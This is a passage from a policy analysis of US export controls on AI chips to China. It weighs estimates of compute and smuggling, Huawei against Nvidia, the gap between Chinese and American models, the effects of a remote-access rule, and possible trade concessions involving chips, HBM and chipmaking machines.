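| Chinese chips | 3.1 | 35% |

All such totals are rough. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Estimates of smuggling differ even more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, far above 7%. But its middle estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents is close to the 0.6 million in the table. Both figures could be right only if smuggling had almost stopped after 2025, which seems unlikely.

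The forecast also predates November's remote-access rule. If BIS enforces the rule well, the largest American share in the table will shrink, and Chinese companies will have more reason to want H200s.

### Have sales slowed Huawei or created dependence?

Chinese chipmakers gained market share as Nvidia's sales fell, which fits Jensen Huang's argument, which implies that Huawei should gain when Nvidia can't sell. But that doesn't mean Huawei made more chips because Nvidia was absent. The Institute for Progress argues that Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can supply, so American sales add to the total instead of replacing Huawei's. For example, if Chinese companies wanted 4 million processors and Huawei could make 1.5 million, Nvidia could sell them a million and Huawei could still sell everything it made. This year's price rises for Chinese AI chips support the institute's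 view, though that view would be weaker if Huawei's output caught up with demand.

Nvidia sales could still slow Huawei because developers find Nvidia's CUDA software much easier to use. Huawei is reportedly working on a way to run CUDA programs on its own chips. Rhodium Group compares this with Huawei's approach to its phones, which ran Android apps until Huawei was ready to launch a fully separate operating system in 2024.

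The firm also saw a problem with letting Nvidia sell China any chip that Huawei can match. Each Huawei advance would give China access to a better American chip, so Beijing would have another reason to fund Huawei.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes a more careful case for sales. Its proposal would allow only chips comparable to those China already makes in commercial quantities, not just as prototypes, and would limit the number sold. The H200 did not meet that standard when Trump approved it, because it was better than anything Huawei was making. It might meet it in 2027 if Huawei delivers the 960DT in volume. The incentive that Rhodium Group identified would remain, but the cap on sales would reduce the reward.

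Chinese companies depend on American chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in China, which argues that the country should get the most advanced chips it can to speed up its AI.

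Washington has gained little leverage from this dependence. When it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Beijing kept its rare-earth licences in place. DeepSeek is now moving towards Huawei's chips, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Rhodium Group thinks a strategy of dependence was arguably viable before October 2022. Since then, Washington has shown Chinese customers several times that it can cut them off.

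### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a Stanford University finding that China had almost closed the performance gap. By late November, Ahmed reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

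Critics of the controls can fairly ask why Chinese models are so close behind American ones when the United States has about 16 times as much computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, cuts the expected lag roughly in half, as much as having four times as many chips would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that distillation fully explains Chinese progress, and the Chinese developer Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes.

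Developers' plans after November's remote-access rule give some idea of how good Chinese models would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, its major releases could go from about six months to more than a year apart, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Another developer, Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may not do so until early 2027 or later. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because it took effect only on November 19.

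ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models. Every 10% of this rented computing power that the rule blocks would set China's computing power back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore assumes that BIS blocks roughly half of the rented computing power. The delay in China's models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can still copy.

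There is some evidence that China can manage without American chips. The American Conservative cites a Chinese model from June 2026 that may rival Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. But ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for six leading models. One model trained on Chinese chips would show that China can build a strong model without American ones, but not that it can do so as often or as cheaply as with them. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by several months. They also limit how many people Chinese companies can serve, an effect that tests of the best models don't measure.

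### Four possible concessions

| Concession | What China gains | How easily Washington could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a company's listing | The company can keep buying US goods that other rules allow | Easily, since BIS can list the company at any time |
| Older finished chips | A known amount of computing power | It can stop later shipments, but delivered chips work for years |
| HBM | More Huawei processors, and more business for Chinese chipmakers | It can stop later shipments, but China keeps its stockpile |
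| Chipmaking machines | The ability to make more processors or memory for years | With difficulty, mainly by withholding parts and maintenance |

How much the US gives up by delaying a listing depends on the company. DeepSeek would gain fairly little from a delay, because other rules already stop it from buying the best American chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies would gain more, since any US parts and tools it could still buy might help it make HBM. Washington could delay DeepSeek's listing in exchange for a few months of mineral deliveries at little risk, but delaying ChangXin's would come closer to a concession on memory.

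Older chips are the easiest concession to measure. Washington could license 20,000 H200s at a time and release each batch only after enough minerals had reached an American stockpile. But Beijing wants few of these chips, so it would probably offer little in return. American customers are also short of chips, and making H200s for China could leave them with fewer if it uses scarce memory or factory capacity.

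Selling China HBM might not give it more computing power at first than selling it H200s. The 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s (six in each) would be enough for 150,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which together have about as much computing power as 75,000 H200s. But Huawei would get the orders instead of Nvidia, so even someone who accepts Huang's argument for selling Nvidia's processors should hesitate to sell Huawei the memory for its own.

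The same reasoning applies more strongly to chipmaking machines. A machine could keep producing chips long after the deal that allowed its sale had ended, while Beijing has so far not suspended its own mineral controls for much more than a year at a time. Rhodium Group points out that Huawei's competitors, such as Nvidia, would want the controls on chipmaking equipment to stay.
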